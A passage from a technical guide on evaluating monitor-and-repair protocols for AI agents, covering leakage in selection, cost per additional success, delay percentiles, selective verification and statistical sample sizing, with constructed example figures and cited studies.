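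This inflates every arm's score. In the constructed example with two replacements allowed, such a selector would raise resampling from 0.916 to 0.9785 and editing from 0.935 to 0.992. It would also shrink the difference between them from 2.0 points to 1.35, because blind draws would also come close to the maximum. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen no gap if HumanEval's original tests had both selected the programs and graded them.

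For the same reason, an operator cannot reach a success rate of pass@k just by drawing k times. In the constructed example, the unaided agent's pass@8 is 0.9999, but selecting with its monitor gives a success rate of at most 0.928, however many attempts are drawn. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which studies coding agents, reports both an "oracle" score, equal to pass@k, and a "practical" score from a selector that uses features such as the number of steps and the overlap between solutions. Failed attempts at a refund desk can do damage, so selection there has to happen before each action runs.

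Some leaks are less obvious than shared tests. A developer may adjust the monitor's instructions after seeing the benchmark's answers, or the same language model may serve as both monitor and grader. In the second case, the grader will probably accept the same wrong actions that the selector accepts. The selector can legitimately use tests that would be available in deployment, such as a software project's own test suite, as long as different tests determine the score.

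### When editing can beat selection

Best-of-n selection can only choose among actions the agent proposes, so editing can help most when the agent rarely or never proposes the right one.

If the agent gets a request right 5% of the time, twenty draws have a 64% chance of including a right action. But the constructed monitor's limit is only 0.16, because wrong actions are so common that they make up most of what it passes. If the editor could still correct 80% of the wrong actions it receives, editing with re-checks would reach 0.72. On requests that the agent gets right more than about 87% of the time, unlimited resampling does slightly better than this editor.

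That calculation assumes that the editor does as well on these requests as on others, but an editor built on a different model may fail on the same ones. In Iyengar's data, the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their answers added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent. All 175 systems that had attempted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26.

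Extra information doesn't guarantee new right answers either. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) let a model zoom in on video frames and retrieve others before answering questions about the video. Across 500 questions, a perfect selector would have scored exactly the same with or without these tools. An editor can add something only if it has information that changes the answer, such as a line in the return policy that the agent has not read.

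Direct comparisons of revision and sampling have had mixed results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that two well-known methods of self-revision did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) favours revision in mathematics, but notes that a mistaken critique can spoil a valid solution. Both papers study models that revise their own work, so they provide little evidence about an editor with better information.

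An evaluator can look for repairs that selection could not have made. The agent draws 20 actions at each checkpoint, and the evaluator keeps only the checkpoints where all 20 are wrong. The editor and a fresh set of blind draws both start from those checkpoints. The fresh draws are needed because 20 failures don't prove that the agent can't find the right action. An agent with a 5% success rate fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time. If the editor often produces the right action where the fresh draws almost never do, a better selector could not have achieved the same result from the agent's own attempts.

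## Measure compute cost and delay

A repair protocol raises the success rate by making extra model calls, which the customer has to wait for. An editor that fixes more errors than a second sample may still be a poor choice if it uses much more compute or takes much longer, so every comparison of protocols needs to include compute and delay alongside success rates.

### What to record for each run

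The evaluator should log the following for every run, including failed runs and runs in which the monitor flags nothing:

- calls to the agent, the monitor and the editor
- input, cached input and output tokens for each call
- money spent, and the price list used
- time from the request to the final action
- environment steps, meaning the actions that actually ran
- minutes of staff time on cases that the protocol hands to a person

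Cached tokens need their own entry because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a call as

(I − R − W)·p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

where I is the total number of input tokens, R the number read from the cache, W the number written to it, O the number of output tokens, and each p the matching price per token.

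Two protocols that use the same number of tokens can cost quite different amounts, depending on how much of their input is cached. Suppose an agent call has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $8 for output, the call costs just under 1 cent. With nothing cached, it costs 2.4 cents. A redraw repeats a history that the agent has just read, so most of its input is cached. An editor built on a different model can't use the agent's cache, so its input is billed at the full price at least once.

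Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 runs on a public leaderboard. The typical published figure was right, but one run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76, apparently because the log had counted cached tokens twice. The leaderboard also listed sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 model at five times their recalculated cost because it had used an old price list. An evaluator can avoid both problems by storing the token counts and applying one price list to every arm.

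The choice of tasks also affects the cost estimate. On a set of software bugs, attempts cost an average of $4.38 for the hardest tasks and $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. An estimate based only on the medium tasks was 20.4% too low. Repair protocols probably make this bias worse, because hard tasks trigger more flags. The constructed monitor flags 33% of actions on hard tasks and 13% on easy ones.

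### Cost per additional success

In the constructed example, the monitor flags 23% of actions. On average, one redraw per flag uses 1.23 agent calls per task, while one edit per flag uses 1 agent call and 0.23 editor calls. If the agent redraws until the monitor accepts an action, the expected number of draws is 1/0.8675 on easy tasks and 1/0.6725 on hard ones, with a mean of 1.32. The monitor must check each draw.

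The table assumes that an agent call costs 1 cent, a monitor call 0.2 cents and an editor call 2 cents. All its figures are constructed:

| Protocol | Agent calls | Monitor calls | Editor calls | Cost per 1,000 tasks | Success | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | $10.00 | 0.800 | – |
| One redraw | 1.23 | 1 | 0 | $14.30 | 0.889 | 4.8 cents |
| One edit | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | $16.60 | 0.916 | 5.7 cents |
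| Redraw until accepted | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 | $15.84 | 0.928 | 4.6 cents |
| Edit until accepted | 1 | 1.29 | 0.29 | $18.28 | 0.940 | 5.9 cents |

The last column is (C₁ − C₀) / (S₁ − S₀), where C₁ and C₀ are the costs per task with and without the protocol. This formula subtracts a baseline, unlike Dokme and colleagues' metric, calls per complete recovery.

The same formula can compare two protocols. Editing until accepted costs $2.44 more per 1,000 tasks than redrawing until accepted and completes about 12 more tasks, so each additional success costs about 21 cents. The 5.9-cent figure is lower because it includes successes that redrawing would also have achieved, so an operator deciding whether to pay for an editor needs the 21-cent figure.

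Each additional success costs much more when errors are rare, because the monitor still checks every action. If the agent erred on only 1% of tasks, editing each flagged action once would add about one success per 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $3.93.

Staff time can cost more than the model calls. Suppose the agent can sample up to three actions, and a person takes over if the monitor rejects all three. If a person has to take over on about 19 of every 1,000 tasks, at five minutes per case and $30 an hour, staff time costs $47 per 1,000 tasks, three times as much as the model calls. A monitor that rejects fewer correct actions could then save more money than a cheaper model would.

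### How the choice of budget changes the ranking

Evaluators often give competing protocols the same number of attempts, as the earlier comparisons with blind resampling did, but the protocols can still use different amounts of computation. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents that design algorithms. With two attempts each, agents that diagnosed their failure before retrying solved 947 of 972 combinations of model and problem, while agents that simply started again solved 920. With ten attempts, the totals were 970 and 963. The diagnosis added a step to each retry, so the comparison did not hold computation equal.

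*Sample More, Reflect Less* matched token use and found that repeated sampling beat self-revision. In Verma's placebo study, reflection with the largest model used 2.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling for no significant gain. Both studies used much smaller models than *DecompGym*, so they don't establish that its result would reverse, but they show why a report that matches only the number of attempts should also include token counts.

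A method's lead over its competitors can also depend on whether they are compared at equal time or equal tokens. *AgentGrad* (2026) presents a method for improving the prompts of multi-agent systems. The method beat its strongest competitor by 5.29 points when both had the same amount of time, but by 3.26 points when both had the same number of tokens.

A method that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among several shorter answers generated in parallel. With a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the single chain needed about a ninth as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, but the parallel answers reached it 1.6 times as fast.

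Generating several answers in parallel can add very little delay. To generate each token, the hardware has to load the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and one load can serve several answers at once. Going from 1 to 16 parallel answers improved accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra delay. Parallel sampling saves time but not compute, because the processor still does the arithmetic for every answer, and a paid service charges for every output token. It also depends on spare capacity, which a busy server may not have.

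### Measure the slowest runs

An average can hide long waits. Suppose that an agent call takes 4 seconds, a monitor check 1 second and an edit 6 seconds. These times are made up, and real ones would vary. If each flagged output is edited once, most requests take 5 seconds and flagged ones take 11, for a mean of 6.4 seconds. Redrawing until the monitor accepts an output takes 5 seconds per draw and has almost the same mean, 6.6 seconds. But the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, is 11 seconds with editing and 20 seconds with redrawing.

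If the agent drew four actions at once, 99.4% of requests would have an accepted action after 5 seconds. Every task would then use four agent calls and four checks, raising the cost per 1,000 tasks from $15.84 to $48. As a compromise, the agent could draw one action first and three more in parallel only if the monitor flags the first. The same 99.4% of requests would then have an accepted action within 10 seconds, with an average of 1.69 agent calls per task and a cost of $20.28 per 1,000 tasks. The evaluator should report the median, 90th and 99th percentiles of delay for each arm, because these three schedules differ mostly in their slowest requests.

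### The price of checking every step

The constructed tasks have only one checked action, but longer tasks multiply the cost of checking. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for a task with n steps, each wrong with probability ε. A perfect verifier checks each attempt at a price of c_v agent calls, and the agent retries until the verifier accepts. If attempts are independent, the expected cost, measured in agent calls, is

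n(1 + c_v) / (1 − ε)

Each attempt uses the equivalent of 1 + c_v agent calls, and a step needs 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, ε was estimated at 0.049. The verifier answered only yes or no, but by token cost each check was equivalent to 0.874 agent calls (c_v = 0.874). A checked chain therefore uses the equivalent of about 31.5 agent calls, compared with 16 for an unchecked one. Only 51 of 100 unchecked chains were correct, so the extra compute may well be worthwhile. Evaluators shouldn't assume that a check uses little compute just because its answer is short.

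If the constructed monitor also cost 0.874 agent calls per check, redrawing until accepted would cost $24.73 per 1,000 tasks and a single edit would cost $23.34. At the monitor's original price, the single edit cost more than redrawing.

False rejections add cost because the agent has to replace work that was already right. If a verifier rejects right actions at rate p_r but never accepts wrong ones, the expected cost is 1/(1 − p_r) times the perfect-verifier cost, or about 11% more when p_r is 0.10. Zhao and colleagues' general formula also allows for wrong actions that the verifier accepts, at rate p_a:

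n(1 + c_v) / [(1 − ε)(1 − p_r) + ε·p_a]

Accepting more wrong actions lowers this figure because the agent stops retrying sooner. In the constructed example, redrawing would take 1.30 draws per task with a perfect monitor and 1.44 with one whose only mistakes were false rejections. The actual monitor also misses errors, which reduces the number to 1.32. A low number of draws per task can therefore mean that the monitor is missing errors, so the success rate is needed to detect them.

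Another way to reduce compute is to check less often. The agent completes k steps, the verifier checks them together, and the software returns to the last accepted state if anything is wrong. With a perfect check, the expected compute is (n/k)(k + c_v) / (1 − ε)ᵏ. Raising k reduces the number of checks but increases the work repeated after each error. On 100 new arithmetic chains, Zhao and colleagues checked every four steps and measured 25.2 agent calls, with one failure. A program did the checking, which is easier to arrange for arithmetic than for customer service. Rolling back also requires reversible steps, so the verifier must check a refund before the agent issues it.

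### Sherlock: choose which steps to verify

Checking even a single output can be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of verifier, including self-critique, critique by a larger model, majority voting and debate between models. One verifier raised delay by up to 28.9 times and cost by up to 53.2 times compared with no verification. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, and some verifiers lowered it.

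Their system, Sherlock, therefore verifies only some steps of a workflow. To find out which steps matter most, Ro and colleagues altered instructions, removed context or replaced outputs in individual steps of more than 100 workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, since a misread instruction can affect every later step. Among the steps in between, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable.

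Sherlock verifies the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until it has used up its budget. For each of these steps, a small trained model chooses the type of verifier with the highest expected value of

accuracy gain − λ × cost

where the operator sets λ according to how much accuracy is worth. On average, Sherlock improved accuracy by 18.3% over running without verification. Its verification cost was 26.0% lower than that of AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error.

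The order of steps comes from injected faults, so it may not match the errors that agents make on their own. Position is also a crude guide for a refund agent, because its last step may be a harmless closing message. Whether a step changes a record probably matters more.

Sherlock saves time by starting later steps while the verifier is still working. If the verifier changes the output, Sherlock discards the later work and runs those steps again. This wastes little computation when verifiers leave most outputs unchanged. They commonly left more than 60% of instruction, coding and mathematics outputs unchanged, but on tasks that called tools, some left only 10% to 13% unchanged. An agent could look up the next order while waiting for a check, but it shouldn't send a refund that the check might reject.

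On a coding benchmark, running ahead reduced the average time to a verified result by 48.7%. On a mathematics benchmark, it reduced the average by 30.6% but the 99th percentile by only 5.5%, so the slowest requests finished only slightly sooner.

### SWE-Verifier: shorter runs that cost more

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, studied where a coding agent should compare alternative actions. At each checked step, the agent proposed several actions and a verifier chose one. This is selection, not editing, but the accounting is the same. In a preliminary study, the MiniMax-M2.7 model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with five candidates at each checked step:

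| Steps checked | Tasks solved | Steps per run | Share of steps checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 46.4 | 0% | 1.00× |
| All | 76.0% | 35.9 | 100% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth | 75.0% | 44.2 | 21% | 1.39× |
| While fixing the code | 76.2% | 45.3 | 9% | 1.35× |
| While finishing the task | 76.6% | 47.7 | 4% | 1.29× |

Checking every step shortened runs by 23%, so an evaluator who counted only environment steps would have reported a saving. But the total cost more than doubled, because the agent generated five candidates at each step and the verifier had to read them. Zou and colleagues derive a formula for how much shorter runs must become for checking every step to break even. With three candidates, the agent's own model as verifier and typical prices, they must become 66% shorter.

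Checking only the final stage did slightly better than checking everything, at a much lower cost. However, each row except the first comes from a single benchmark run, and the baseline varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The costs for the two stages also exclude the model that identified the agent's stage. The table is much better evidence that checking everything is expensive than that checking the final stage improves success.

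Zou and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each proposed action. When the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the same model chose among them. This raised the share of tasks solved from 75.47% to 77.20%. The agent generated alternatives at only 3.43% of steps, and the total cost was 1.09 times the baseline. With another agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share solved rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the baseline cost.

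Without the special training, the small model reached 76.93% at 1.20 times the cost, so training may have reduced cost more than it improved success. The reported cost also excludes running the small model, which scores every proposed action. An operator would have to add the cost of its hardware and a share of the one-time cost of training it on 30,000 labelled actions.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, each additional solved task took as much compute as 264 ordinary runs when the verifier checked every step, 26 when it checked the final stage, and 5 with the trained model. The gains are so small that these ratios could change a great deal if the experiment were repeated.

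### Plot success against cost

These comparisons are easier to read on a graph with average cost per task on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. Each protocol and setting gets one point, and so do the unaided agent and the blind controls.

A protocol is dominated if another costs no more, succeeds at least as often, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. In the constructed example, redrawing until accepted dominates a single edit because it costs $15.84 instead of $16.60 and succeeds on 92.8% of tasks instead of 91.6%. If only cost and average success matter, the single edit is the wrong choice however much a success is worth. If an editor call cost less than about 1.7 cents, the single edit would be cheaper and no longer dominated, so the evaluator should update the graph when prices change.

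The remaining protocols form the frontier. A higher success rate on the frontier always costs more, but each additional success costs less where the line between two points is steeper. *AgentBalance* (2025) joins the frontier points with straight lines to find the success rate at any chosen budget. An operator can reach any point on a line by randomly assigning some tasks to the protocol at one end and the rest to the protocol at the other. At $14.30 per 1,000 tasks, for example, a mixture of unaided runs and redrawing until accepted would succeed on 89.4% of tasks, compared with 88.9% for one redraw at the same price.

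*AgentBalance* calculates token cost and delay separately, which is sensible for repair protocols too. The single edit costs more than unlimited redraws and has lower average success, but its 99th percentile delay is 11 seconds rather than 20. A company whose customers wait in a live chat might reasonably prefer the single edit.

Points on the graph also need error bars. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance in 27 of the 35 steps between neighbouring points on the frontiers, across seven benchmarks. A protocol that appears narrowly dominated may therefore deserve a larger test before anyone rejects it.

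## Decide how many tasks and repeated runs are needed

An evaluator can reduce uncertainty by adding tasks or by running the same tasks more often. Running 400 tasks once each gives a much more precise estimate of performance on new tasks than running 20 tasks 20 times each.

### Differences between tasks and chance within a task

An agent's average score depends on which tasks the test contains and on chance in each run. Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of runs of each, and τ² the variance of the success probability ρ between tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger set, the variance of the average score is

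(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

and its square root is the standard error. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

For the unaided agent in the constructed example, τ² is 0.0225 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is 0.1375. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.0 points with one run per task, 2.2 with five and 1.7 with twenty. More runs of the same tasks can't bring it below 1.5 points. Running 500 tasks once each takes as many runs as running 100 tasks five times each, but lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.8.

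Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that ignoring this structure can make the standard error much too small. They simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. The average score was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave the same average but a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value. As they added runs, up to 100 per task, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking even though the test still had only 20 tasks.

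To calculate the correct standard error, the evaluator computes each task's success rate over its N runs, divides the variance of those M rates by M, and takes the square root. This variance already includes the random variation between runs of the same task, so the evaluator doesn't need to add it separately.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its more probable answer, the randomness within each question disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and repeated runs can't reduce variance between questions.

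### Claims about the benchmark and claims about other tasks

If the claim is only that editing helps on these 500 tasks, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs of the same task, and enough runs can make that error as small as the evaluator likes. A claim about new tasks, such as next month's refund requests, also has to account for the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled.

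*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the first kind of error. The researchers tested coding agents in twelve configurations, running each ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and scores still varied at temperature 0. Given a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. That many runs could show an improvement on this benchmark, but would not establish the same improvement on other software bugs.

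The two standard errors can differ widely. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. For a session of four runs per task, random variation between runs of the same task gave a standard error of 1.01 percentage points. The usual binomial formula, which treats all 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a standard error of about 3.0 points for a wider set of similar tasks. The binomial formula therefore overstates the error for a claim about these 128 tasks and understates it for a claim about the wider set.

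Tasks may also be related. If 50 tasks are variations on one return policy, an agent that misreads the policy may fail all 50. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. If a test's mix of tasks differs from what the agent will meet in use, no formula or number of runs can correct for that.

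### The error of a pass^k score

Because the k-run subsets behind the unbiased estimate of pass^k overlap, the estimate is less precise than their number suggests. For one task, Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance as the sum, for r from 1 to k, of

[C(k, r) · C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)] · (ρ²ᵏ⁻ʳ − ρ²ᵏ)

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r runs. Two such subsets contain 2k − r different runs, so the probability that both consist only of successes is ρ²ᵏ⁻ʳ. If they shared no runs, it would be ρ²ᵏ. The difference is the covariance due to the shared runs, and the sum averages it over all possible overlaps.

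On an easy task in the constructed example, the true pass^8 is 0.66. The standard error of its estimate is 0.47 with 8 runs and 0.28 with 20, so a pass^8 score from one task is very imprecise. Averaging over tasks reduces the error, but the standard error for a wider set of tasks must also include the variance of ρᵏ between tasks. With 100 constructed tasks and 8 runs of each, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points for pass^8 and 2.0 for average success.

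The formula requires ρ, which evaluators usually replace with the observed success rate. If all runs of a task succeed or all fail, the estimated error is exactly zero. This understates the uncertainty, because an agent with a 55% chance of success still passes five runs out of five about 5% of the time.

Strong agents often get the same result every time they repeat a task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate computers, Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully succeeded every time on 42 tasks and never fully succeeded on six. The estimated error was therefore zero for those 48 tasks, and the estimate of chance variation within tasks came entirely from the other two.

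A task whose runs all succeed or all fail gets an estimated variance of zero. For average success over many tasks, higher estimates on other tasks offset these zeros if the evaluator estimates each task's variance as p(1 − p)/(N − 1), where p is the task's observed success rate and N is its number of runs. The result is still unreliable when only a few tasks have both successes and failures. For a claim about a single task, an exact binomial interval is safer than a standard error of zero.

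### Compare protocols task by task

When two protocols attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should analyse the difference between their scores on each task. A task that is hard for both then has little effect on the comparison, but it would add noise to two separate averages.

With one run per protocol, the usual choice is McNemar's test. Suppose that only editing succeeds on u tasks and only blind resampling succeeds on v tasks. Tasks where both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better, so the test uses only these discordant pairs:

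(u − v)² / (u + v)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If u is 40 and v is 20, the value is 6.7. Statistical software offers several versions of the test. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, this basic version and the "mid-p" version have similar power, while the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions need considerably more pairs.

With several runs per protocol, the evaluator can compare the number of successes on each task using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test leaves out tasks with no difference, ranks the rest by the size of the difference, and checks whether improvements or losses have the higher ranks. It counts partial improvements, such as a rise from one success in three runs to two, but doesn't estimate the gain in percentage points.

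A bootstrap draws M tasks at random from the test, with replacement, and keeps all runs of each task under both protocols. It calculates the difference between the protocols, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Li and colleagues computed their intervals for average success this way, keeping all 20 outcomes of each task together. When tasks are related, the bootstrap should draw whole groups, as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does with families of tasks for tool-using agents. The same procedure gives intervals for cost per additional success and for the slowest response times, which have no simple error formula.

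### Repeated runs of computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* to study why agents fail tasks they can sometimes do. Each agent attempted 361 OSWorld tasks three times under each condition. The researchers counted a task as reliable for McNemar's test only if all three runs succeeded, and compared the number of successes per task for the Wilcoxon test.

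One experiment is close to a comparison of repair protocols. It added three conditions. In the first, the researchers rewrote unclear instructions to state what the grader would check. In the other two, an agent that failed could try up to five more times, with either only a notice that it had failed or feedback from a simulated user. For example, when an agent asked to make Times New Roman "the default font" changed it for one document, the simulated user explained that the change should apply to all new documents.

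The table gives average success, followed by the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Retries with a notice | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

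Retrying with only a notice raised average success about half as much as retrying with feedback for Kimi, and slightly less than half as much for the other two models. Feedback did 4 to 10 points better than the notice, but the reported tests compare each condition only with the original instructions, so they don't show whether this difference is significant. The simulated user knew what the grader expected, and the grader decided when the agent should retry, so an editor without the answers would probably achieve less.

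The two tests sometimes gave different results. With clearer instructions, Claude had a significant net gain of 22 reliable tasks, but its rise in successes per task was not significant. For Kimi, the net gain of 9 reliable tasks was not significant, but the rise in successes per task was. An evaluator who picks the test after seeing the results has two chances to find a significant effect.

With randomness removed from the models' output, two agents completed 20 and 19 more tasks reliably, and a third completed 20 fewer. Cosmetic changes to the desktop, such as a different cursor size and dock position, reduced the number of tasks Claude completed reliably by 20. Plans based on earlier runs eventually raised GPT-5's number by 27. Claude's fell by 15 after the first round and had recovered most of that loss after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that unclear instructions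 and changes of strategy between runs both contribute to unreliability, and that removing randomness alone doesn't solve the problem.

The study's four results tables cover 48 tests, each with a 5% significance threshold. If none of the changes had any effect, two or three tests would still be significant by chance, on average. The largest gains are far too big to be due to chance, but some of the borderline results may be false positives.

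Holm's correction deals with this problem. With m comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose editing is compared with three controls and the p-values are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.04. The first passes because it is below 0.0167. The second fails because it is above 0.025, so the third fails too, even though it is below its own threshold of 0.05. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

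### The sample size for a 2.7-point difference

In the constructed example, one edit per flag succeeds on 91.6% of tasks and one blind redraw on 88.9%. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, running each arm once per task. The number of tasks needed depends on how often exactly one of the two arms succeeds on a task.

If both arms start from the same flagged action, they can differ only after a flag. Suppose the monitor flags a wrong action on a hard task. The editor corrects it with probability 0.80 and the redraw with probability 0.65, so exactly one of them is right with probability 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.41. Similar calculations for the other cases give these constructed figures per 1,000 tasks:

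| Flagged action | Number | Exactly one arm right | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, easy task | 18.75 | 23% | 4.3 |
| Right, easy task | 47.5 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Wrong, hard task | 131.25 | 41% | 53.8 |
| Right, hard task | 32.5 | 36.5% | 11.9 |
| Total | 230 | | 74.5 |

The discordant share is therefore 0.0745. If each arm instead runs the task from the start, the agent may propose a right action in one arm and a wrong one in the other, for reasons unrelated to the protocol. The arms then disagree on 4.3% of easy tasks and 28.7% of hard ones, for an average discordant share of 0.165.

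A standard formula for McNemar's test, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used to plan a comparison of two medical screening tools, gives the number of pairs as

n = [1.96·√P + 0.84·√(P − d²)]² / d²

Here P is the discordant share and d the difference, which is 0.0266 before rounding to 2.7 points. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The two results are

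- same flagged action: (1.96 × 0.2729 + 0.84 × 0.2716)² / 0.000709 ≈ 820 tasks
- separate starts: (1.96 × 0.4062 + 0.84 × 0.4053)² / 0.000709 ≈ 1,820 tasks

Starting both arms from the same point more than halves the size of the test. It also lets the evaluator run the two arms on only the 190 or so flagged actions, since the rest of the 820 tasks end the same way in both. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* points out that other approximations give slightly different numbers, so these figures are only a guide.

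Total gain is much easier to detect. The difference between editing and no intervention is 11.6 points and the discordant share is 0.124, so about 70 tasks are enough. A test large enough to show that a protocol works may therefore be more than ten times too small to show whether the repair information helped.

Repeated runs can replace some of the tasks. If the evaluator averages several runs per arm and analyses the difference on each task, the constructed example needs roughly these numbers of tasks:

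| Runs per arm | Same flagged action | Separate starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 1,820 |
| 5 | 210 | 370 |
| 10 | 140 | 190 |

In the first column, a run means a new edit or redraw from the same flagged action. The savings are this large because editing has a similar effect on most tasks in the example. If the true benefit of editing varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the evaluator would need at least 250 tasks, no matter how many runs there were. The benefit of a real protocol may well vary that much. For example, an editor that knows the return policy helps only on tasks where the policy matters.

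A pilot on separate tasks can estimate the discordant share, which strongly affects the result. If the number of tasks is already fixed, the evaluator can calculate the smallest difference the test is likely to detect. With 500 tasks, one run per arm and a discordant share of 0.0745, that difference is about 3.4 points, so the test would often miss a real advantage of 2.7 points.

Finding no significant difference between two protocols does not show that they are equally good. To support that claim, the evaluator has to decide beforehand what range of differences is too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must come from chance or a fault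 in the test. Comparing two sets of runs from the blind arm would provide the same check on a repair experiment.

### Choices to fix before the test

The evaluator should first write down the primary measure, including the two arms, the statistical test and, for pass^k, the value of k. For a claim about repair, the primary measure would normally be the repair-specific gain. Naming one primary comparison also reduces the number of tasks needed. If the 2.7-point difference were one of three equally important comparisons, it might have to pass Holm's strictest threshold, which would take about 1,100 tasks instead of 820.

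The monitor's threshold should come from separate development tasks, because choosing it on the test tasks favours whichever setting scored well by chance. If ten settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1 point, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.5 points better than it was, which is more than half the difference the test is meant to detect.

The evaluator has to set one retry limit for both arms before calculating the sample size. With re-checking and up to three replacements, the expected advantage of editing in the constructed example falls from 2.7 points to 1.5. If the discordant share stayed the same, the test would need about three times as many tasks.

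Finally, the plan needs a stopping rule. If an evaluator tests the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. The simplest rule is to run the planned number of tasks and test once. If early stopping would save a lot of money, a threshold of 0.01 at each of the five points keeps the overall chance below 5%. The plan should also include a rule for repeating crashed runs, because an evaluator who decides case by case may favour one arm without noticing.
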